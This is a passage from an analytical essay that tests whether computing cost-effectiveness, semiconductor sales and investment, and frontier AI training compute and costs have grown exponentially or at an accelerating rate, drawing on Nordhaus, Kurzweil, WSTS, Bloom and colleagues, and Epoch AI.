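| Before 1945 | 0.6% a year (not distinguishable from zero) | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45% a year | 1.5 years |
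| 1955–1965 | 43% a year | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% a year | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% a year | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% a year | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% a year | 1.1 years |

Progress sped up most during the war years, and it sped up significantly again around 1985. The slowdown before the second speedup was less certain statistically, and Nordhaus could not explain it.

The halving time also got longer for three decades in a row. This counts against both smooth accelerating curves, in which it should shrink throughout. The curves can be reconciled with the data only if the slowdown was a long run of chance, correlated deviations from the trend, which Nagy and colleagues' model allows. Nagy and colleagues had read Nordhaus's paper, and said explicitly that they did not interpret their own best-fitting break dates as technological revolutions.

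Much of the evidence for acceleration depends on the years before 1945, which have the worst data. Nordhaus found performance and price figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates for the same early machine could differ by a factor of three. Many calculators could not multiply, so he assumed that their operators multiplied by adding repeatedly. AI Impacts calls growth before the 1940s small and ambiguous. Two of the four long series it compared build on the same earlier collection by Moravec, so agreement among the four is weaker confirmation than it looks.

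A rough calculation shows how much the curves depend on the data from before 1940. Each curve is set to match the total growth in MIPS per dollar before 1940 and the total from 1940 to 2000, then extended to 2014.

| Curve | Growth in MIPS per dollar, 2000–2014 |
|---|---|
| Single exponential through the whole period | about 50-fold |
| Two exponentials joined in 1940 | about 310-fold |
| Double exponential | about 270,000-fold |
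| Hyperbola | infinite in late 2005 |
| What happened | about 3,200-fold |

The joined exponentials are ten times too low, and the double exponential is about 85 times too high. The single exponential matches only the overall total because its growth rate is constant. A proper regression would not force the curves through these totals, so its hyperbola could have a much later singularity.

The ranking of the double exponential and the joined exponentials also depends on the estimate of how fast adding machines improved before the war. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) puts the improvement from 1900 to 1940 at a thousandfold. With that figure in place of the slower prewar growth, the double exponential forecasts an improvement of about 30,000-fold. Its error is then about as large as that of the joined exponentials, but in the opposite direction. The hyperbola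 still overshoots badly, with a singularity around 2018.

The early data have another weakness as evidence for the investment feedback described in the previous section, because there was no semiconductor industry before World War II. A bend in the trend that comes from replacing gears with electronics provides little evidence about whether rising chip investment has made chips improve at an accelerating rate.

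### Kurzweil's chart, extended to 2023

Kurzweil's version of the record is a chart of calculations per second per $1,000 for machines from across the twentieth century. The double exponential that he fitted to it appears in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is calculations per second per $1,000. The formula gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. It reaches 10¹⁶ around 2023, which was Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain.

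*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, added one graphics card to the chart, AMD's $270 RX 7600, rated at 21.4 trillion operations per second. The post's curve gave a current doubling time of 0.93 years, compared with two to three years in other recent studies. The post projected that performance per dollar would rise roughly 1,000-fold by 2030, while exponential growth would give about 10-fold.

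The author argued that the slower estimates covered too short a period. Studies of the GPU era cover only one technology, which will level off as earlier ones did, while the long trend includes whatever replaces it. The author admitted having no idea how a 1,000-fold gain could happen, but did not want to bet against a curve that had held for 123 years.

The numbers are not very consistent. Doubling every 0.93 years gives about 185-fold growth over seven years. If the doubling time shrinks as in Kurzweil's formula, where it is already 0.91 years in 2023, growth is about 260-fold. Reaching 1,000-fold would require an average doubling time of 0.70 years. Asked about this, the author described the equation as "simply an eyeballed curve fit to Kurzweil's own curve" and said the 1,000-fold figure was read off the plot. The author guessed a lower bound of 100-fold, which the curve supports.

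Another commenter asked how the model would have done on past data. Kurzweil's formula, which he fitted to twentieth-century machines, can be checked against the RX 7600, a graphics card from 2023. If one of his calculations counts as one floating-point operation, the card offered about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second per $1,000. This is less than a hundredth of the formula's value for 2023 and matches its value for 2016. Between the formula's value for 2000 and the RX 7600, performance per dollar doubled about every 1.5 years. The formula's own doubling time falls from 1.2 years to 0.9 over that period.

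This check covers the switch from ordinary processors to GPUs, so the author's objection to short, single-technology studies doesn't apply to it. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) also took new chip types and cloud computing into account. It found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. The peer-reviewed version, *21st century progress in computing* (Hampton), dates the slowdown from 2010.

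A commenter who had designed chips reached a similar view from Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware. The first 100-fold gain after 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the one ending with the RX 7600 took eleven. The implied doubling time rose from 0.9 to 1.7 years, so progress slowed. But the list is poor evidence. AI Impacts tried for about half an hour to substantiate the list's 2015 entry and failed, and the entry was more than ten times cheaper than any price it could find.

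Nordhaus's figures don't support the post's further claim that anyone using an exponential to forecast a decade ahead would have been consistently wrong throughout the past century. A forecaster who extended the previous decade's rate would have expected too much progress in 1955, 1965, 1975 and 1995, and too little in 1985. Some errors were enormous. In 1985 the forecast would have been about a 9-fold fall in the cost of computing, but the cost fell by a factor of nearly 1,700. Exponential forecasts of computing deserve wide error bars, but they would not always have been too low.

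Other commenters objected that transistors cannot be smaller than atoms and that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The author replied that the chart concerns price as well as speed, so cheaper manufacturing could continue the trend even if chips stopped getting faster. One commenter added that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, reportedly kept 80 to 90 percent of the sale price as profit, so performance per dollar would be about ten times higher if its chips sold at manufacturing cost.

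The chip designer replied by citing company accounts. In the year to January 2024, Nvidia made an operating profit of $33 billion on revenue of $61 billion, after research and other costs that the reported margins excluded. Giving up all of that profit would have produced a one-time improvement in performance per dollar of about 2.2-fold. AMD, whose card the post had used, made $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion, so it had almost no profit to give up.

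Falling prices don't appear to be driving the trend in recent AI chips either. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's GB300 with the P100 of 2016 and found that the newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Cost-effectiveness improved about 37-fold, doubling roughly every 1.7 years, and nearly all of that improvement came from faster chips.

One of the post's defenders saw little wrong with looking at the hundred-year trend, and noted that people who explain why computing can't get any cheaper have so far always been wrong. This is a good reason not to forecast a halt, but it doesn't help with the choice between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, since computing keeps getting cheaper in both cases.

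### The test since 2023

A 0.93-year doubling time means growth of 111 percent a year. In Epoch AI's series on AI chip purchases, performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It rose 2.5-fold over those eleven quarters. The post's doubling time implies a nearly 8-fold rise over the same period, even if the doubling time did not shrink further.

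The two measures differ, though, and some of the differences favor the post. Kurzweil's chart follows notable machines, while Epoch AI averages over all purchases. The average lags when a better chip is on sale but most of the money still goes to older or more expensive ones. Epoch AI's figures for individual chips show how much this matters.

| Comparison, early 2023 to end of 2025 | Rise in performance per dollar |
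|---|---|
| Average purchase | 2.5-fold |
| Nvidia's H100 to Nvidia's GB300 | 2.9-fold |
| Best chip from any designer | at most 4.6-fold |
| Nvidia's H100 to Google's TPU v6e | about 7-fold |
| Doubling every 0.93 years | 7.8-fold |

The third row is an upper limit. A mixed group of chips in early 2023, which included Google's, averaged 1.28 times the H100's later cost-effectiveness, so the best of them was at least that good. Google's TPU v6e, the best chip in the data, scored 5.9 on the same scale. It was in the data by the third quarter of 2024, and no chip beat it in the next five quarters. Someone who looked only at records up to that quarter might have concluded that the 0.93-year pace was holding.

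The seller's margin explains why the fourth row comes so close to the post's figure. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google designed the TPU v6e for its own use, so its price is what Google paid its manufacturing partners. Moving from an Nvidia chip to a Google one therefore removes most of the seller's margin from the price as well as adding performance, and an outside buyer could not have got that gain at Google's price.

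Number precision can distort comparisons even more. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and the post's table mixed formats. It listed Nvidia's RTX 4090 at 83 trillion operations per second. A commenter pointed out that this was the card's general-purpose speed, and that its specialized AI circuits reach 661 trillion with 8-bit numbers, or 1,321 trillion if the calculation can skip half of them. The speed recorded for the same $1,600 card can therefore vary by a factor of 16, depending on which operations are counted. That difference equals almost four years of progress at the post's pace.

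Epoch AI avoids this by counting bit-operations, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. This leaves out a saving for AI developers who can use shorter numbers, but that saving is limited because a number can't have less than one bit.

Inflation matters less over such a short period. Without adjusting for it, Epoch AI's growth rate would be 45 percent a year instead of 49 percent. The adjustment is more important for a chart that spans a century, and MIRI could not find out whether Kurzweil had made it in a later version of his chart. Both approaches also rely on peak speeds from specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach.

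## Spending by the semiconductor industry since the 1960s

Chip sales grew 15 to 20 percent a year until the mid-1990s but only about 5 percent a year between 2000 and 2022. If cheaper chips attract investment that makes chips cheaper still, the industry's budgets should have grown at an increasing rate instead. Sales will more than double in 2026, mostly because memory chips have become much more expensive.

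### Sales

Sales provide the longest record of the industry's size and fund most of its investment. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a nonprofit that chip companies founded in 1986, collects monthly shipment figures from manufacturers around the world. WSTS values chips at their actual selling prices, so its totals are not adjusted for inflation. It excludes manufacturers that make chips only for their own use.

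Sources for earlier decades are less rigorous, but they agree fairly well. SiliconIndia's *Historical Trends* puts average growth from the 1950s to the mid-1990s at 15 to 20 percent a year, and Pitcher's *Ball of confusion* gives 16.1 percent for 1975 to 2000. The University of Kiel's lecture notes, *Moore's Law and what it Means*, use data from Siemens and Infineon to plot sales from 1960 to 2000 on a logarithmic scale. The plot is nearly a straight line, consistent with exponential growth.

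Sales then fell from $204 billion in 2000 to $139 billion in 2001, the worst downturn the industry had seen. In 2023 they were $526.9 billion, down 8.2 percent from about $574 billion in 2022, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body (SIA, 2024). Sales grew 26 percent in 2025 to $796 billion, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796B*. EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reports a forecast of $1.80 trillion for 2026.

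| Period | Growth in sales, not adjusted for inflation | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–2000 | 16.1% a year | 4.6 years |
| 2000–2022 | 4.8% a year | 15 years |
| 2022–2025 | 11.5% a year | 6.4 years |
| 2025–2026 (forecast) | 127% | 10 months |

In a double exponential the doubling time shrinks by the same ratio every decade. Here it tripled and then collapsed.

The growth rate in the second row depends on the years chosen. Comparing 2000 with 2022 is fair because both were peaks just before a fall. Starting from the 2001 low instead gives 7 percent a year, still less than half the earlier rate. Inflation explains only a small part of the slowdown. US consumer prices rose almost 5 percent a year in the first period and about 2.4 percent in the second, so real growth fell from about 11 percent a year to a little over 2 percent.

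Even with the boom, sales are far below the old trend. Extending the 16.1 percent growth rate from 2000 gives sales of $5.4 trillion in 2022 and $9.9 trillion in 2026. The forecast for 2026 is less than a fifth of the $9.9 trillion figure. An accelerating curve with the same growth rate in 2000 would have overestimated sales by even more.

Fitting only the last three years gives a very different result. If each annual total represents the pace of sales at midyear, a hyperbola passes exactly through 2024, 2025 and 2026 and reaches its singularity in mid-August 2026. That date has passed. Chen (2026) reports in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* that the industry sold $517.7 billion of chips in the third quarter, and WSTS expects growth to slow to 44 percent in 2027. Any three points with rising growth rates will produce a hyperbola like this one, or something close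 to it.

No published study appears to have fitted a double exponential or a hyperbola to semiconductor investment. Nagy and colleagues' six series measure the technology's performance and its price to buyers, not the industry's spending. The claim that chip investment grows superexponentially therefore lacks statistical tests comparable to those for cost-effectiveness.

### Chips as a share of the economy

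One older series does seem to accelerate. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, expressed the value added by US chip manufacturing (its sales minus the materials and services it bought) as a share of US GDP. The share was 0.09 percent in 1965, 0.13 percent in 1975, 0.26 percent in 1985 and 0.70 percent in 1995. It grew by about 4 percent a year in the first decade, 7 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third.

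The last increase in the share's growth rate, however, came from slower growth in the rest of the economy. US GDP growth in current dollars fell from nearly 10 percent a year between 1975 and 1985 to less than 6 percent a year between 1985 and 1995, mainly because inflation fell. Chip manufacturing itself grew about 13 percent a year between 1965 and 1975, about 18 percent in the next decade and 17 percent in the one after, so its growth sped up once rather than steadily.

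World chip sales stopped growing as a share of world GDP after 2000, and were about 0.6 percent in both 2000 and 2022. Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, also describes the share as roughly flat in *Dr. Strange-AI-Guys, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, but puts it below 0.3 percent. He counts only integrated circuits and may measure world GDP differently. Hutcheson calls it "the greatest bargain in history" that the industry spent two decades making its products enormously better without getting a larger share of the world's income for them.

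The share will be nearly 1.5 percent in 2026. Hutcheson doubts that this will become a problem before 2030 and guesses that sales will grow 15 to 25 percent a year through 2035. That would roughly restore the growth rates of the 1970s and 1980s, but growth would still be exponential.

### What chipmakers reinvest

Investment data cover a shorter period and a narrower group of companies than sales data. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), uses SIA data on US chip companies, again without adjusting for inflation. These companies' combined capital and research spending rose from about $28 billion in 2001 to $119.5 billion in 2024, or 6.4 percent a year, with faster growth since 2020. Research made up a little over half of the 2024 total.

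This investment stayed close to 30 percent of the companies' sales throughout. The small model of demand and investment given earlier assumed that the industry reinvests a fixed share of its revenue, which is a good approximation for US companies over these two decades. Investment could therefore accelerate only if sales did. World sales grew 6.8 percent a year over the same period (SIA 2025), almost exactly as fast as US investment.

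The US figures can't simply be scaled up to estimate world spending. US companies spend 17.7 percent of their sales on research, while Korean and Taiwanese companies spend about 12 percent and Japanese companies about 6 percent. Many US companies also design chips and pay other companies to make them. Much of the factory spending behind their products therefore appears in the accounts of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC's capital expenditure has been 30 to 50 percent of its revenue since 2009, except in 2021, when it peaked above 50 percent.

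### Rock's law

People who argue that chip investment must be accelerating often point to the cost of building a chip factory. Rock's law holds that this cost doubles every four years. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, this was the second, less famous law of Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who credited it to Intel board member Arthur Rock.

Rock's law holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, which is a constant growth rate of 19 percent a year. Even if costs had followed the law exactly, their growth would have been exponential, with no acceleration in the growth rate. In fact, costs have fallen behind the law since the early 2000s. ICLE puts the cost of a leading factory at a few million dollars in the late 1960s, the low billions in the early 2000s, and $10 billion to $20 billion or more today. If those first two figures are taken as $4 million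 in 1968 and $2 billion in 2002, the cost doubled every 3.8 years over that period, then only every seven to ten years from 2002 to 2025. Had the law continued to hold after 2002, a factory would now cost about $108 billion.

The cost of developing a new generation of memory chips followed a similar path. According to the Kiel notes, it rose from $200 million for the 1979 generation to $5 billion for the 1997 generation, doubling every 3.9 years. The estimate for the next generation, in 2001, is $7 billion, which would slow the doubling time to about eight years.

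Total spending on factories is the average cost of a factory multiplied by the number built. An industry that builds eight factories for $1 billion each, and four years later builds four for $2 billion each, has followed Rock's law without increasing its total spending. If the cost of a factory rose 19 percent a year and the money available rose 6.4 percent a year, as it did for US companies, the number of new factories would fall by about a tenth every year.

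Until the 1980s, chip companies normally designed their chips and made them in their own factories. As factories became more expensive, most companies could no longer keep one busy enough to pay for itself. ICLE describes how they turned to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, a foundry, serves hundreds of designers whose orders peak at different times, so fewer factories can do the same work. Its capital expenditure fell from about $36 billion in 2022 to $29 billion in 2024, although leading factories were not getting cheaper.

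A more expensive factory can also produce more. Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of processing a square centimeter of silicon rose 5.5 percent a year between 1983 and 1998. A growing fraction of the chips on each wafer worked over the same period, so he concludes that the cost per square centimeter of usable silicon stayed roughly constant. If so, the rising price of factories mostly reflected a larger output of working chips, each with more transistors than before.

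### Research effort and Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) is the most careful study of what the industry's spending achieved. It is the source of the pattern Cunningham and colleagues cited, in which steady progress requires ever larger inputs.

Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the number of transistors on a processor, which doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year. They measured research input by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, including firms that have since disappeared, and dividing the total by the average income of college-educated men in the United States. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, which removes the effect of rising pay as well as inflation.

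This research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014 while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed about the same, so an average researcher in 2014 contributed one eighteenth as much to that growth rate as one in 1971. In Kurzweil's equations, doubling spending doubles the rate of improvement, so an 18-fold increase in effort would have made transistor counts double every six weeks by 2014.

The estimated growth in research effort depends on which research is counted, because much of what chip companies study has little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. The narrowest measure counts each company's research in proportion to the share of its patents that are for semiconductors. Intel's share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. Effort across the industry still rose 8-fold on this measure, and 26-fold on the broadest. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold on the narrowest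 measure, but Intel is a poor guide to the industry because it did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

*Must-Read*, an entry on the website of the research center Equitable Growth, objects to measuring researchers' productivity by percentage growth in chip density. It argues that chips had become tens of millions of times as dense, so the next doubling added vastly more transistors than a doubling in 1970 had, and it is unsurprising that this took about 25 times as many researchers. Measured in transistors added per chip, each researcher's contribution rose more than 100,000-fold. This is a fair complaint about the phrase "harder to find", since progress in ideas need not be measured in percentages. It doesn't affect whether growth accelerated, because that depends on the percentage rate, which did not rise despite an 18-fold increase in research effort.

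### Where this puts the feedback loop

In the model of demand and investment, growth accelerates only if λ(ε − 1) is greater than β, where λ measures how well extra research turns into faster progress, ε is the price elasticity of demand, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1. Research productivity fell about 7 percent a year while transistor counts grew 35 percent a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. This is the lowest value in any field they studied, compared with more than 3 for the US economy as a whole.

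With those values the condition becomes ε > 1.2. Growth accelerates if a 1 percent fall in the price of computing increases the quantity purchased by more than 1.2 percent. Using the other measures of research effort changes the threshold slightly.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Continuous growth rate | Growth accelerates if ε is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow measure | 8-fold | 4.8% a year | 1.14 |
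| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% a year | 1.19 |
| Broad measure | 26-fold | 7.6% a year | 1.22 |

Changing λ doesn't change the threshold. Bloom and colleagues also tried λ = 0.75, assuming that larger research teams duplicate some of each other's work. Research productivity then falls 5.1 percent a year instead of 6.8, which lowers β to about 0.15. Since λ and β are both a quarter lower, the threshold, 1 + β/λ, is still 1.19.

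These numbers can't show that the loop is strong enough to accelerate, because Bloom and colleagues treat growth as steady and choose the β at which rising difficulty exactly cancels rising effort. If falling prices paid for all of the extra research, ε would be 1.19 and the industry would be on the boundary between slowing and accelerating, as in the earlier example of a steady history.

If a growing workforce and government programs accounted for 2 of the 6.8 percentage points, the elasticity is only 1.14 and the loop is too weak. The loop could be strong enough only if something held research back while falling prices pushed it up, such as companies reinvesting a shrinking share of their sales. Among US companies, that share has not shrunk since 2001.

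Sales figures allow a rough check on the elasticity. From 1975 to 2000 chip sales grew 16.1 percent a year, while the world economy grew about 7 percent a year in current dollars. Flamm reports that the quality-adjusted prices of memory chips and processors fell roughly 30 percent a year between 1974 and 1995. If falling prices caused all the growth in sales beyond that of the economy, the elasticity was about 1.2, again at the boundary. The true figure was probably a bit lower, because some of the demand for personal computers and cell phones would have existed even if chips had stopped getting cheaper.

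From 2000 to 2022, chip sales only kept pace with the world economy. The same calculation gives an elasticity of about 1, well below every threshold in the table. Cheaper chips did not raise the industry's revenue relative to the economy in those years, so the loop lacked the extra money it needed.

### More expensive chips in 2024 to 2026

Sales then rose sharply, by 19.7 percent in 2024 and 26.2 percent in 2025. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) puts sales in the first half of 2026 at $702 billion, up 102 percent on a year earlier. In the first nine months of the year, the industry sold $1.22 trillion of chips, about 50 percent more than in all of 2025. In December 2025, WSTS (2025) had forecast only $975 billion for all of 2026.

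Memory chips account for nearly four fifths of the increase expected in 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *WSTS预测* (2026) that WSTS expects memory sales to rise 345 percent, to $1.02 trillion, and sales of logic chips, the category that includes AI processors, to rise 55 percent. Comparing sales with purchases of chipmaking machines helps show how much of this increase is new production. SEMI (2026), the equipment makers' trade association, puts those purchases at $135.1 billion in 2025, and in a July forecast SEMI (2026) expected $165.9 billion for 2026.

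| Billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | Rise, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory sales | 166 | 229 | 1,020 | 6.2-fold |
| All other chip sales | 465 | 566 | 783 | 1.7-fold |
| Total chip sales | 631 | 796 | 1,803 | 2.9-fold |
| Equipment purchases | 117 | 135 | 166 | 1.4-fold |
| Equipment as a share of sales | 19% | 17% | 9% | |

Equipment purchases in 2025 were only 15 percent higher than in 2024, and new machines take time to install and tune, so factories in 2026 can't have produced nearly twice as many chips as a year earlier. The equipment forecast is several months older than the sales forecast and may prove too low, but SEMI (2026) reported in September that second-quarter purchases were up 23 percent on the year, the same rate forecast for 2026 as a whole.

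Higher prices account for the rest of the growth. Hutcheson calls chip inflation the main driver of the market and puts growth in constant dollars at only 11 percent. If that figure holds for all of 2026, average prices have roughly doubled. Gartner (2026), a research firm, also names memory prices as a reason for the acceleration. It expects sales of DRAM, the working memory in computers and AI servers, to rise 247 percent and those of NAND flash, which stores data, 372 percent.

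The chip industry's sales can soar without any increase in the computing it adds to the world. In a hypothetical example, a company makes a million memory chips a month at a cost of $6 each and sells them for $10. AI companies then bid the price up to $40. Monthly sales quadruple from $10 million to $40 million and profit rises from $4 million to $34 million, but the company still makes a million chips a month.

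This growth also doesn't fit the feedback argument, in which falling prices lead buyers to spend more. Here buyers spent more while prices rose, because AI demand increased faster than factories could respond. Some of the profits will still pay for new factories and research, but the increase in demand came from outside the feedback loop.

The case for acceleration is stronger if memory chips are excluded. Sales of all other chips grew 7 percent in 2024 and 22 percent in 2025, and WSTS's forecast implies 38 percent for 2026, which would be the third straight year of rising growth rates. But the rise starts from the slump of 2023 and partly reflects higher prices, and Gartner forecasts only 22 percent growth for the same chips in 2026. WSTS's figures for 2027 imply growth of less than 40 percent, so the growth rate would more or less stop rising. Pitcher describes the industry's usual cycle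 as two years of 20 percent growth, one slow year and one year of falling sales, so three good years are not enough to distinguish a new trend from an unusually strong upswing.

Memory prices also stopped falling during a boom in the early 1990s. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), a speaker recalled that DRAM prices, after falling for fifteen years, stayed flat from 1992 to 1995. Chip sales roughly tripled in that period. Then the industry had too many factories, memory prices plunged, and total sales fell about 10 percent. A curve fitted to sales in 1995 would have shown strong acceleration, for much the same reason as one fitted in 2026.

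AI demand may well last longer than the PC boom did, and Gartner expects memory to stay scarce through 2027 even as new factories open. But equipment makers expect a surge in investment that gradually fades. SEMI forecasts that purchases of DRAM equipment will grow 39 percent in 2026, 27 percent in 2027 and 15 percent in 2028.

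## The cost of single frontier training runs

The cost of the largest training runs has grown roughly 2- to 3.5-fold a year since 2016, far faster than chip sales. Epoch AI has at various times estimated the growth at 2.4-fold a year, 2.8-fold a year (a doubling every eight months) and 3.5-fold a year. These estimates come from different samples and methods, so the differences between them don't establish that growth is accelerating. The most direct published test of whether growth is hyperbolic or exponential used computation instead of dollars, and it found that growth among the largest models had slowed.

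### Putting a price on a run

Developers seldom publish what a run cost, so researchers usually estimate it by multiplying chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they ran) by a price per chip-hour.

The simplest way to price chip time is to use what a cloud company charges to rent the chip. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* uses the rates for three-year contracts, because large customers can negotiate prices well below the published ones.

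The paper's preferred method treats the developer as the owner of the chips and counts the value they lose during the run. It assumes that old chips lose value as fast as new chips become more cost-effective, which leaves a chip with about 72 percent of its value after a year. The formula is

hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start of training × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the continuous annual rate of loss. Electricity comes on top. It depends on the chips' rated power, the fraction of that power they draw in practice, the overhead for cooling, and the price per kilowatt-hour.

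In a hypothetical example, a developer has a cluster of 25,000 chips that cost $40,000 each, including servers and networking. A 100-day training run on the cluster, starting a year after the chips came on the market, uses 60 million chip-hours.

| Method | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| Purchase price of the whole cluster | $1 billion |
| Purchase price spread evenly over two years of use | $137 million |
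| Rental at $2 per chip-hour | $120 million |
| Value lost during the run, plus electricity | about $70 million |

The second row follows Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which assumed that developers replace their hardware every two years.

Real estimates differ just as much. For GPT-4, *The rising costs* puts the hardware's lost value plus electricity at $40 million and the hardware's purchase price at $800 million. Nana Bianca's *Charted*, a list of training costs probably based on rental prices, gives $79 million.

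The gap is wider for Gemini Ultra, which Google trained on its own TPU chips. The list gives a cost of $192 million, and the paper gives $30 million. Google doesn't sell TPUs, so the paper uses a rough estimate of what one costs. For the fourth generation, that estimate is about $5,200, between an estimated manufacturing cost of $2,200 and the $12,100 that a comparable Nvidia chip would have sold for. Whether GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra was the most expensive run of 2023 depends on the method used.

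The cost estimates for two models can be checked against reported spending. Meta's training log for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, against estimates of $1.5 million from rental prices and $0.7 million from lost value. For BLOOM, an open model from a large research collaboration, the project's budget implies about $1.2 million for the final run, against a rental estimate of $2 million and a lost-value estimate of $0.8 million to $0.9 million. The rental estimate was closer for OPT-175B, and the lost-value estimate was closer for BLOOM. *The rising costs* gives its own estimates a 90 percent range from 0.3 to 4 times the stated figure for models trained on GPUs, and a slightly wider one for TPUs.

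Errors this large matter less for a growth rate, because a method that doubles every estimate leaves it unchanged. In the paper, costs grew 2.4-fold a year when estimated from the chips' lost value and 2.5-fold when estimated from rental prices, even though the rental estimates were about twice as high on average. Changing the assumed rate at which chips lose value hardly affected the trend either.

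An error that affects some years or developers more than others changes the estimated growth rate. Excluding models trained on TPUs raises growth in the paper's data from 2.4-fold to about 3-fold a year. The difference may come partly from the guesses about TPU costs and partly from dropping nearly half of the models.

When the chip-hours used in a training run are unknown, researchers estimate them from the training computation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide a model's FLOP by the chip's peak speed and by its utilization, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. They then multiply the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. They assume a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for the main part of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. Under these assumptions, the highest cost estimate for a given model is 4.7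 times the lowest.

### Epoch AI's test of the curves

In 2024 Epoch AI fitted four curves to the computation used to train AI models between 2010 and May 2024: a plain exponential, a piecewise ("kinked") exponential, a piecewise exponential whose level can also jump at the break, and a hyperbola. The table gives each curve's BIC score, which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, relative to the plain exponential's. A negative number means the curve scored better than the plain exponential.

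| Models | Kink | Jump | Hyperbola | Resamples in which the hyperbola beat the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | +6.2 | +9.5 | +2.7 | 24% |
| Ten largest at release | −37.9 | −44.2 | +36.7 | 0% |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | −20.9 | −19.2 | +39.1 | 0% |
| Notable language models since June 2017 | +10.5 | +12.1 | +10.5 | 0% |
| Ten largest language models | −14.9 | −15.5 | +18.7 | 0% |

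The last column shows how much the ranking depends on particular models. Epoch AI drew 1,000 random resamples of the data, in which some models appear several times and others not at all, and refitted every curve to each resample.

For all notable models, the two fits are close. The hyperbola followed the data slightly better than the exponential, and its cross-validation error was about 1 percent lower. The improvement was too small to justify the extra parameter, but a difference of 2.7 points is only weak evidence against the hyperbola. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

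The kinked exponential did worse on BIC than the hyperbola but beat the plain exponential in 42 percent of resamples, probably because its movable break can fit the noise in points that a resample repeats. The growth rate after the kink had a 90 percent interval from 3.9-fold to more than 100,000-fold a year, because the break sometimes fell in late 2023, with only about ten models after it. The hyperbola's 24 percent is not the probability that growth is hyperbolic.

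The result was much clearer for the ten largest models. Both curves with a break fit better than the exponential in every resample, and the break was a slowdown, though its size is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's preferred summary leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their computation to generate practice games. Without them, growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year after a kink in 2018, though the kink could lie anywhere from late 2016 to mid-2019. With them, growth after the kink was 3.3-fold a year. If the level can also jump at the break, later growth was 4.4-fold a year with the AlphaGo systems and 4.8-fold without them.

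Epoch AI offered a tentative explanation. Early deep learning experiments were small compared with what the available hardware allowed, so developers could scale up quickly just by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

The hyperbola scored 37 points worse than the exponential among the largest models, but this gap exaggerates how badly it fits. A hyperbola whose singularity is far enough away is almost straight on a logarithmic chart, so a freely fitted one can nearly match any exponential. It should score worse only by the penalty for its additional parameter, which is about 4.5 points for the roughly 90 models that the published scores imply. Epoch AI's hyperbola fitted the data worse than the exponential even before the penalty, so the fitting procedure probably stopped before the curve had straightened out. Correcting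 the fit still wouldn't favor hyperbolic growth, because an accelerating curve can't follow a slowdown.

For Google DeepMind's largest models, an exponential with a jump scored 34 points better on BIC than a plain exponential but predicted held-out models about 9 percent worse in cross-validation. Epoch AI kept the plain exponential and found no decisive evidence that Gemini Ultra marked an acceleration at the company.

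The evidence for acceleration is stronger over a longer period. Training computation grew much more slowly before 2010 than after, which Epoch AI noted could be a sign of smoothly accelerating growth. But a single change around 2010, when deep learning took off, would produce the same pattern. The four-curve comparison could not distinguish between these explanations because it began in 2010.

### Catching up can look like acceleration

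The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, while that of all notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010. If the trend for all models were plotted first and the language-model trend after it, the doubling time would appear to fall from six months to less than four.

Language models started far below the largest systems of the time. Growth among the ten largest language models slowed around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 brought them level with the rest of the field. After that, it was about 5-fold a year (90 percent interval: 3.1 to 7.3), similar to the rate for the largest models generally.

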